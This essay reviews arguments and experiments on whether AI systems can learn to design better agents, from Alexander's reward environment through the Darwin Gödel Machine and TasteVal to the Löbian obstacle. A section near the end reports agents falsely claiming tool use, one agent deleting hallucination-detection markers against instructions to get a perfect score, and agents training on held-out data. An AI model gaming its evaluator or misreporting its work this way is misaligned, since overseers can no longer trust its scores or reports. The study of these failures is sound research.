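Alexander argues that rewarding an agent for typing out the exact source code of an existing RL agent would not teach it to design agents. Typing out a given text takes none of the ingenuity that design does, just as an environment that drills one fixed strategy does not teach chess. He concedes that the example shows how much care it would take to define what it means to reward agent design.

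His own environment still has this problem to some extent. If the encoding allows comments or blank spaces, a parent that has found a good child can resubmit it whenever k is large enough and fill the remaining keystrokes with padding. Its rewards stay high even though it is only copying. M_f could give a lower reward for a child that resembles earlier ones, but then f would also have to measure novelty.

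He also considers rewarding an agent for typing its own source code, which would be an elegant way to produce a capable child agent. He doubts that an agent could do this, because there are limits on how well it can know its own code.

RL might help to create general AI without ever learning to design an agent, for example by leading to a better programming language or a more efficient chip that human researchers would then use. Alexander does not deny this, but he would not call it a direct path. By the same logic, a word processor would be enough for general AI, since it also helps researchers.

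That is a fair answer to Silver and his co-authors, who claimed a direct path. It is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because indirect improvements such as better chips and programming tools contribute fully to one.

### A good child can be a poor parent

M_f represents one step of Good's loop, in which one machine designs another. For the loop to continue, the child has to become the next designer, but M_f has no mechanism for this, so someone outside has to make the best child the next parent. Within M_f, the same parent remains the designer and improves only through a fixed learning rule, which is what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement.

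The child may not be good at designing agents. Alexander notes that a high score on f does not ensure a high score in M_f, because f combines performance over many environments and M_f is only one of them. Similarly, a candidate can win most of the votes without winning a given person's vote. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves the related point that no single environment is a good measure of intelligence by itself.

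Suppose a parent that scores 10 on f can design either of two children. The first scores 12 but can design only agents that score 3. The second scores 11 and can design agents that score 13. M_f gives the parent a reward of 12 for the first child and 11 for the second, so the parent learns to design the first, even though only the second can design agents better than itself.

In Chalmers's terms, f corresponds to G, an agent's intelligence, and the reward in M_f reflects G′, the intelligence of what the agent can design. His proportionality thesis says that G and G′ rise together. M_f rewards a parent for raising its child's G, regardless of the child's G′, so if the thesis is false, even perfect training in M_f will not produce a line of agents that are each better at design than the last.

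One could try to fix this by changing f. Let f₀ measure how well an agent learns chess. Let f₁ be an agent's average reward in the environment built on f₀, so that an agent with a high f₁ designs good chess learners. Let f₂ be an agent's average reward in the environment built on f₁, so that an agent with a high f₂ designs good designers of chess learners. This is the earlier regress in terms of reward functions, and each new function ensures good design for only one more generation of agents.

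Defining f as an agent's own score in M_f, so that it covers all generations at once, is circular. A parent's score depends on its children's scores, theirs depend on the grandchildren's, and so on, so the scores are never determined. Alexander found the same circularity in evolutionary fitness. A mixture would avoid it, for example the agent's score on ordinary tests plus half the average score of its children. Each further generation would then count for half as much as the one before, and the total would stay finite as long as the test scores were bounded. But scoring one agent would take a lot of compute, because it would mean training the agent as a designer, then training its children, and so on for as many generations as the compute allowed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that takes a similar approach, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose makers found that benchmark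 scores did not match an agent's potential for self-improvement and used the performance of its descendants instead.

In Alexander's illustration, a child does not automatically inherit what its parent learned about design over a vast number of turns. That knowledge is stored in the parent, and the child consists of whatever code fits into k keystrokes. The child may have a better learning rule, but it begins as ignorant as its parent once was and has to go through M_f from the start before it can design anything. Human researchers avoid this by writing down what they know. A parent could likewise put advice or a library of useful code into the child, but M_f rewards this only if the additions also raise the child's score on f.

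Design skill is most likely to be passed on when f tests something close to design. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that rewrite their own code. If engineers select such agents for coding ability, they also get better self-modifiers, because modifying an agent is a coding task. If they selected for poetry instead, the agents might write better poems without getting better at changing themselves. An f based on programming and machine learning research is closer to agent design than one based on chess or small random programs. Even then, the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that an agent can be an excellent engineer but a poor judge of what is worth building.

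### If the answer is yes, and if it is no

Alexander would like someone to use an existing measure as f and run the best available RL agents in M_f. If their children were good, that would in a sense automate AI research. If the children were better than the agents that designed them, he would find it "most astonishing" and perhaps the beginning of the singularity, a common name for the outcome of an intelligence explosion. He is sceptical that this would happen, but leaves his reasons outside the scope of the paper.

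His earlier work suggests some possible reasons. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argued that under idealised conditions a machine that designs another will rank higher than its creation on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. He took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, explored a possible exception for machines that design a child together. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, also argued that traditional RL probably won't lead to general AI, because its rewards are real numbers, which cannot accurately represent the structure of better and worse in some tasks.

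Sceptics once said that computers would never master chess, and later said the same of Go. Alexander suggests that they "need to think bigger" and might instead claim that computers will never master agent design, which would be a more defensible position. He takes no position on whether that claim is true.

If agents learned to design agents from reward alone, this would be strong evidence for the conjecture of Silver and his co-authors, and it would provide a way to train the designers that Good's argument requires. It would not yet establish Good's premise that a machine can design something better than itself, because a parent can earn good rewards in M_f by designing children worse than itself, as long as f gives them respectable scores. Even if the children were better, each parent could earn more than the one before it by smaller and smaller amounts, until progress stalled.

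Researchers would also need to check a success against something other than f. RL agents are good at finding bugs in video games, and Legg and Hutter warn that an agent could cheat on a test of their kind by learning the order of the environments. A parent with millions of attempts might learn to write children that cheat this way. Scores on f would then rise with each generation while the agents became no better at anything else.

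If one RL algorithm failed in M_f with one choice of f, that would be very weak evidence that reward cannot teach agent design, since f might be a bad measure or the training too short. A general proof would be far more damaging to the claim that reward is enough. By Alexander's argument, RL would then lack an ability that humans have, and could not be a direct path to general AI.

Good's argument would hold even then, because it requires only that machines can design machines, however they learned to do it. Today's language models learn to predict text, including published code, before any reward training begins. Alexander's imaginary parent needs many turns to find, by chance, a child that answers 0 forever, but a model trained on the published code for PPO could write a working learner almost at once. If such models become good agent designers, it will be hard to say how much of the skill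 came from reward. Silver and his co-authors could not easily cite that skill as evidence for their view, and it would fit the prediction in *Reward Is Not Enough* that a general AI needs parts that learn without reward. A bigger threat to an intelligence explosion is that AI systems, however they are trained, may be able to reproduce the agents people have already invented but not improve on them.

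## Experiments in which AI systems design learning algorithms and agents

Alexander's environment M_f would reward an agent for the agents it designs. Researchers had machines designing learning systems well before he described it in 2021, and their experiments bear on his question. The experiments differ in what the machine designed, who chose the measure of success, whether the product became the next designer, and whether the gains continued or levelled off. Good's argument depends most on the last two. A machine that designs excellent image classifiers does not start a loop of self-improvement, because image classifiers cannot design anything.

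### Networks and learning rules

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced neural architecture search. One neural network, the controller, designed another, choosing details such as the number and size of its filters. Their system then trained the second network on small photographs and rewarded the controller based on how well that network classified photographs not used in training. After 12,800 attempts on 800 graphics processors, the best design performed about as well as the best human designs. A machine had therefore used reinforcement learning to learn to design neural networks five years before Alexander asked his question. But the networks it designed classified images or predicted text. They did not learn from reward, and none of them could replace the controller as the designer.

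AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, gave its search more freedom by starting from empty programs and mutating them using basic mathematical operations. It kept the programs that learned simple tasks best. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them, which people had known for decades.

Neither project designed an RL agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) came closer by having a machine learn an agent's entire update rule, including both what to predict and how to learn from its predictions. The machine developed this rule in toy environments, but agents using it also made reasonable progress in Atari games.

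A larger project produced a rule that competes with the best human designs. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *disco rl*, the web page for their paper in *Nature*. The team includes David Silver and Satinder Singh, two of the four authors of *Reward is enough*. Their method, DiscoRL, works like this:

1. Create a large population of agents and put each in its own environment.
2. Have each agent choose actions and also make extra predictions, which have no assigned meaning.
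3. Let a shared "meta-network" turn those predictions and the agent's rewards into a loss, the quantity that the agent's learning tries to reduce.
4. Calculate how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and adjust it in the direction that helps.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The meta-network starts random, so at first the agents follow a meaningless learning rule. As the rule improves, the extra predictions start to track useful things, such as large rewards that are about to arrive.

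The first version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey that has since been updated, reports that it averaged 13.86 on those games, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 beat MuZero, one of the strongest human-designed agents, but this is less impressive because the rule was discovered on the same games. ProcGen is a better test because the discovery process never used its games. Disco57 outperformed published methods there without any modification.

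People chose the games and the measure of success, which was reward in those games. DiscoRL became a stronger learning rule when Oh and colleagues searched with more varied environments and more experience, but the search procedure itself did not improve. The agents DiscoRL trains play games and do not search for learning rules, so the next search would start with the same human-built procedure.

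Language models can now search for learning rules by writing ordinary code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) let them change only the internal learning logic. The optimizer and the network, which had two layers of 256 units, stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the new rule. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three well-known algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC. Language models edit the code, and the search uses most of its computing power on the edits that look promising. The edited versions of all three algorithms learned better than the originals, and sometimes completed tasks on which the original code failed. Some of the same mechanisms appeared in independent searches, which suggests that they did not arise just by chance.

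Alexander gave DQN and PPO as examples of algorithms that took ingenuity to invent. Improving them is easier than inventing them, since the language model starts with working code and was trained on a lot of text about how people have modified it. But it is still design work that RL researchers are paid to do.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own AI training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same kind of search to almost any program whose results a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from its database and prompts language models to change them. It compiles and scores the results, and adds only the best correct programs to the database. To keep the database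 from filling with near-copies, it can maintain separate populations or reserve places for programs that differ in length or complexity.

AlphaEvolve's uses include circuit design and improving code produced by compilers, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Two other uses are directly relevant to self-improvement because they made Google's own computing more efficient. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's main AI model. This made that code 23% faster on average, even though AlphaEvolve was given no details of the hardware.

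Since AlphaEvolve uses language models such as Gemini to propose changes, Gemini can help reduce the computing needed to train its own successors. This is a feedback loop, but the gains are small compared with what an intelligence explosion would need. Doubling Google's computing resources would take about a hundred improvements of 0.7%. The matrix code is only part of training, and if it took a tenth of the total time, a 23% speed-up would save about 2%. Neither improvement makes a model more capable unless Google uses the saved computing for more training or experiments.

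The next designer is the next Gemini model, not the faster code, and that model owes most of its ability to the rest of Google's research. AlphaEvolve's feedback loop therefore includes the whole company, much as Eth and Davidson describe, and AlphaEvolve's own contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's.

Using AlphaEvolve also takes considerable human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Before such a run, the researchers typically built the test environment, tried a small search, worked out what had gone wrong, and removed new computing bottlenecks as the search grew.

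### An agent that rewrites its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the product does become the next designer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Their system replaces the proof with a test. It works on coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold, and it changes only the scaffold:

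1. **Archive.** The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. **Self-edit.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record on a task it failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
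4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. **Return to the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system then chooses another parent.

The weight in step 2 is w = s × h. The first factor, s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), rises with α, the share of tasks the agent solves. The second, h = 1/(1 + n), falls with n, the agent's number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no working children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

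Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. The language model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. Its weights stayed fixed, as did the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They also used Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks. To find out which parts of the loop mattered, they ran versions that each had one part changed.

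| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursive self-improvement, because its agents improve while their designer stays the same. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement did not require the improved agents to become designers. The other 11 points are a rough estimate of what recursion added, since the full system cost more than twice as much to run and search results vary from run to run.

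There is also more direct evidence that the improved agents were better designers. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. The gains in that version also tapered off quickly.

Always choosing the best agent did about 10 points worse on SWE-bench than the full system. Two of the final winner's ancestors scored below their own parents, and a search based only on current scores would probably have abandoned them. These experimental results support the worry that M_f, which depends only on the child's current score, would reward the wrong children, because a good child can be a poor parent.

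Part of the measured improvement came from selecting an agent that happened to suit the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. The best agent's score on the full benchmark was still more than double the starting agent's.

The system made sensible, fairly ordinary improvements. It gave its agents tools for viewing part of a file and replacing specific text, whereas the original tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. It also had them make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one. The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left many easy improvements to find. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results had been checked, but worse than the best commercial ones.

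How well these improvements carry over to other models depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the new scaffold raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than for the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the scaffold developed with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only a little over one point each. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result suggests that the scaffold mainly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

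It is unclear whether a longer run would have produced further gains. A scaffold can help a model use its ability, but that ability limits how much the scaffold can help. For this reason, Ord also doubts that redesigning the scaffold alone would achieve much. Zhang and colleagues hoped that later versions would rewrite their own training code and produce new models, but the researchers did not attempt this because of the computing cost.

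### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems changed other parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by how well their descendants perform. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its own tools while working on a software problem, with no separate period of evolution beforehand. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so a discovery in one branch of the family tree can help agents in another.

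The hyperagents that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built in 2026 remove a more basic restriction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can edit its own tools and workflow, but not all of the process that produces improvements. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several domains. This ability brings the designs closer to what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, in which gains improve whatever is doing the improving.

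Schlak (2026) wrote in the July *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could already optimize small parts of its own software. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak there was about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune had a stake in this forecast because a company he co-founded had raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

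### Choosing which experiments to run

The systems described so far try many candidates and keep the ones that score well. This is practical when each test takes little time and computing power. If each test takes hours or days on expensive chips, the designer has to choose a few experiments carefully and learn as much as possible from them. Researchers call this skill research taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' research taste on eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, training a small language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, it splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI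 chip, and can last up to 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became its baseline.

The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly from task to task, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight, refusing the other. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because of their salaries.

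Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that progress often slows towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score many hours earlier even if its own final score is only a little higher.

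The distinction affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that improvements in taste alone would produce singular growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in the largest AI projects as in small tasks that use one chip and have a fast, reliable score.

To look for new ideas, they had an AI judge sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups: ordinary tuning, new combinations of known methods, modified methods, and inventions with a component not found in the literature. The judge found no inventions among these submissions or among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either; 20% were tuning, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. The tasks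 apparently reward skilful use of known methods, so they are a poor test of whether models or humans are original enough to invent the next transformer.

### Why another experiment found poor judgment

In the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, published in August 2026, agents wrote two very poor papers, which seems to contradict TasteVal. The age of the models explains little of this, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers and also took the TasteVal tests as a Researcher. Its multiplier there was 0.84, not clearly different from the experts' 1. The same model was therefore close to expert level at one kind of research and far below it at another, although the two experiments used different scaffolds and settings.

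In TasteVal, the researcher receives a fixed problem and can get a numerical score after each experiment. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agent instead received a broad question and had to decide what evidence would answer it, when it had tested an idea fairly, and whether the answer was interesting enough to publish. The agent's first ideas were good, and the human authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But one agent that had planned to explore for 42 hours settled on a method after 5.

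Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version between these two extremes. For four tasks, they hid the scoring method and gave the models no scored examples, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Still, both drops are consistent with the idea that much of the models' apparent taste depends on having a clear score.

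The agents in these experiments also tended to draw conclusions from too little evidence. In TasteVal, the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment drew large conclusions from small tests.

Neither experiment had the agents choose a research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and produced five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. AI reviewers may be poor judges of novelty, but in the NeurIPS experiment, the human reviewers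 also complained that the agents' papers made no novel contribution.

Training a model to choose better research questions is difficult because people disagree about which ones are good. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on which proposal was better. Even so, Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

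How much this weakness matters for an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI progress comes from raising well-defined scores. If most of it does, the TasteVal results are the better guide, and AI systems may already be able to speed up much of the work. If progress depends on occasional new ideas that pursuing existing scores would not have led to, the NeurIPS experiment is more relevant. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work is of each kind.

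### When the designer games the score

All these systems improve whatever their evaluator measures, which may not be what people wanted. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not, and in a separate trial the researchers asked the system to fix this. Their evaluator detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. Sakana AI, a company that helped build the system, reported that one agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions. The evaluator could then find no false claims and gave the agent a perfect score, though the problem remained.

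In the main SWE-bench run, the model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests for the tasks that the parent agent had failed, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no sign of this. The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not rule it out, because that gain was measured on the same tasks. But the agent also improved from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used during that run and where memorised answers would not have helped.

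In TasteVal, an AI auditor looked for submissions that had earned their score by breaking the rules, and people checked each one it flagged. The most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of violations partly to careful design of the tasks and instructions, so it does not show that the same models would follow the rules in a less carefully designed evaluation.

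A search can also exploit a score without breaking any rule. When researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, the probes often did worse on new data than on the data used to optimize them, and people had to find out why. With 2,500 designs to choose from, some will do well by luck. The researchers reduced this problem by testing each design several times with different random starting points, which meant each evaluation took more computation.

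Gaming the score matters more in a loop than in a single search. A bad probe that gets a good score wastes money, but an agent that gets an undeserved score in the Darwin Gödel Machine becomes more likely to be chosen as a parent. Its trick can then spread to its descendants while the scores continue to rise. Honest agents can also fail. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment did not hide bad results and readily gave up their more attractive claims, but they still did poor research. An honest designer also needs to recognise good work. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

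### How far this answers Alexander's question

Alexander asked whether an agent can learn from reward to design RL agents. Separate experiments have achieved parts of this. The controller in neural architecture search learned from reward, but it designed networks for images and text. DiscoRL used reward to produce a learning rule that rivals human ones, which makes it hard to claim that machines cannot do this kind of design well. But its designer was a fixed optimisation procedure that adjusted the meta-network's parameters, not an agent that took actions and received a reward for each agent it designed. People had also already designed all of the RL agent except its learning rule.

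RLDiscover's language models write code for RL algorithms, which is close to what Alexander meant by design. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents design new agents, which can then become designers themselves. An agent's success affects which agents remain in the archive but does not change the language model. AlphaEvolve also improves its programs by selection. Alexander denied that evolution counts as learning from reward, because selection among organisms does not give any of them a reward signal, and the same argument applies to selection among agents or programs. These systems are good evidence that AI can design parts of agents, but weak evidence that it can learn to do so from reward alone.

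A more direct test would be to train a language model on tasks like those in TasteVal, rewarding it for the quality of the systems it produces. This would resemble M_f with a practical measure in place of universal intelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically for this kind of taste. One obstacle is the price. At their figure of $2.50 an hour for a chip, a full 40-hour attempt costs $100 in computing alone, so a million attempts would cost $100 million. A model that can already write learning algorithms should need far fewer attempts, but much of its skill would have come from human text.

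## Can a designer know that its successor is better?

A loop of self-improvement needs some way to tell better successors from worse ones. Suppose half of a designer's proposals would raise its ability by 10% and the other half would lower it by 10%. If it adopts 100 proposals without checking them, it ends at about 60% of its starting ability. If it adopts only the 50 good ones, it ends at about 117 times its starting ability. With a check that is right three times out of four, it would typically reach nearly ten times its starting ability. The check therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but its accuracy matters a great deal.

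A designer can try to prove that a successor is better, or test it. A proof gives certainty about whatever its assumptions cover, but it may be impossible to find. A test works on almost any program, but its result can be wrong by chance and covers only what the test measures.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as an RL algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of each operation and what its makers know about the environment. The axioms also define its utility, for example the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine works like this:

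1. The problem solver deals with the environment while the searcher writes programs that would change the machine's code.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that running one of these programs now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the program, which may replace anything, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that adopting the current rewrite now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

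The Gödel machine has remained impractical because such proofs are so hard to obtain. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) locates the difficulty in finding an adequate model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems. Uncertainty is not the main difficulty, since the axioms can include probabilities. An engineer who wants to change how fast a language model learns would normally train a model with each setting and compare them. A proof would have to derive the result from axioms about the training data, the model's billions of parameters and the tasks it will later face.

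By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some real improvements have no proof and the machine has to ignore them. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much without a proof either. But humans adopt useful changes without proofs all the time, including nearly every advance in machine learning.

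*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) shows that a check based on proofs misses infinitely many improvements. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program beats an old one requires proving that the old one never outputs 1. That may mean proving that the old program runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

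### The Löbian obstacle

Even if proofs were easy to find, a designer that relied on them would have trouble trusting a successor as capable as itself. It cannot check all of the successor's decisions in advance. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The designer therefore has to reason about its successor in more general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

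Löb's theorem blocks the general argument that whatever a successor does will be safe because it will act only after proving that its action is safe. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P, true or false, would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can prove the statement only when it can already prove P.

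Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out in 2013 what this means for agents that modify themselves. Suppose agent A acts only on proofs in a formal system T, and is considering whether to build agent B, which will also act only on proofs in T:

1. A knows that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. To conclude that b will be safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
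3. A has to prove this statement in T for every action that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it for a particular b only if T can already prove that b is safe.

A therefore has to check B's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter agent. A could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation would lose mathematical strength. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

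### Ways around the obstacle

*Vingean Reflection*, a blog post written after a MIRI workshop, reviews several partial solutions. One of them, Marcello's waterfall, lets an agent approve an unlimited line of successors, each slightly different from its parent. But this design allows the procrastination paradox, in which every agent trusts its successor to reach the goal and leaves the work to it, so the work never gets done. A modified version called the consistency waterfall avoids the paradox, as does another design called model polymorphism.

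Both still have gaps. A waterfall agent cannot trust an exact copy of itself, so it wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can trust a copy, but only for some of its goals. Most of these designs also have trouble trusting their own past work. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true.

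Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

Reasoning with probabilities may be a more practical solution. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way. The paper sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would have no reason to rewrite themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. One of them also assumes that the agent's separate decisions are consistent with one another.

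To see why the decisions have to fit together, suppose an agent chooses a button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times. Demski and his co-authors assume that such cases do not arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

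Their results concern whether an agent would want to keep its properties, not whether it could recognise a better successor. In their model, an agent can achieve through its own choices anything a rewritten version could, but real designers build successors partly because they cannot work out the best choices themselves.

The Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that insist on formal proof. AI companies train new models without proving that they will act well. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but studied proofs because they were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

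### Alexander's Knight-Darwin law

The Löbian obstacle limits what a designer can prove about its successor. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander made the stronger claim that an idealized agent always ranks higher on a certain measure of intelligence than any agent it designs alone.

The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals with programs that he calls notations. A program is a notation if everything it prints is also a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints:

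- A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0.
- A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.
- A program that prints the program for ω stands for ω + 1.

An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named by a notation that the agent knows to be valid. Alexander argues that a high score requires creativity, because an agent that has repeated its known techniques as far as they go needs a new idea to name a much larger ordinal.

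His theorem applies when a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful:

1. Imagine that someone orders Y to spend eternity listing all the notations it knows.
2. Because X knows Y's code, it can write a program P that prints the same list. X does not need to run P.
3. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation. X therefore knows that P is a notation too.
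4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those on the list, which is Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows, including P. So X's score is higher than Y's.

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of agents that each create the next in this way must end. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

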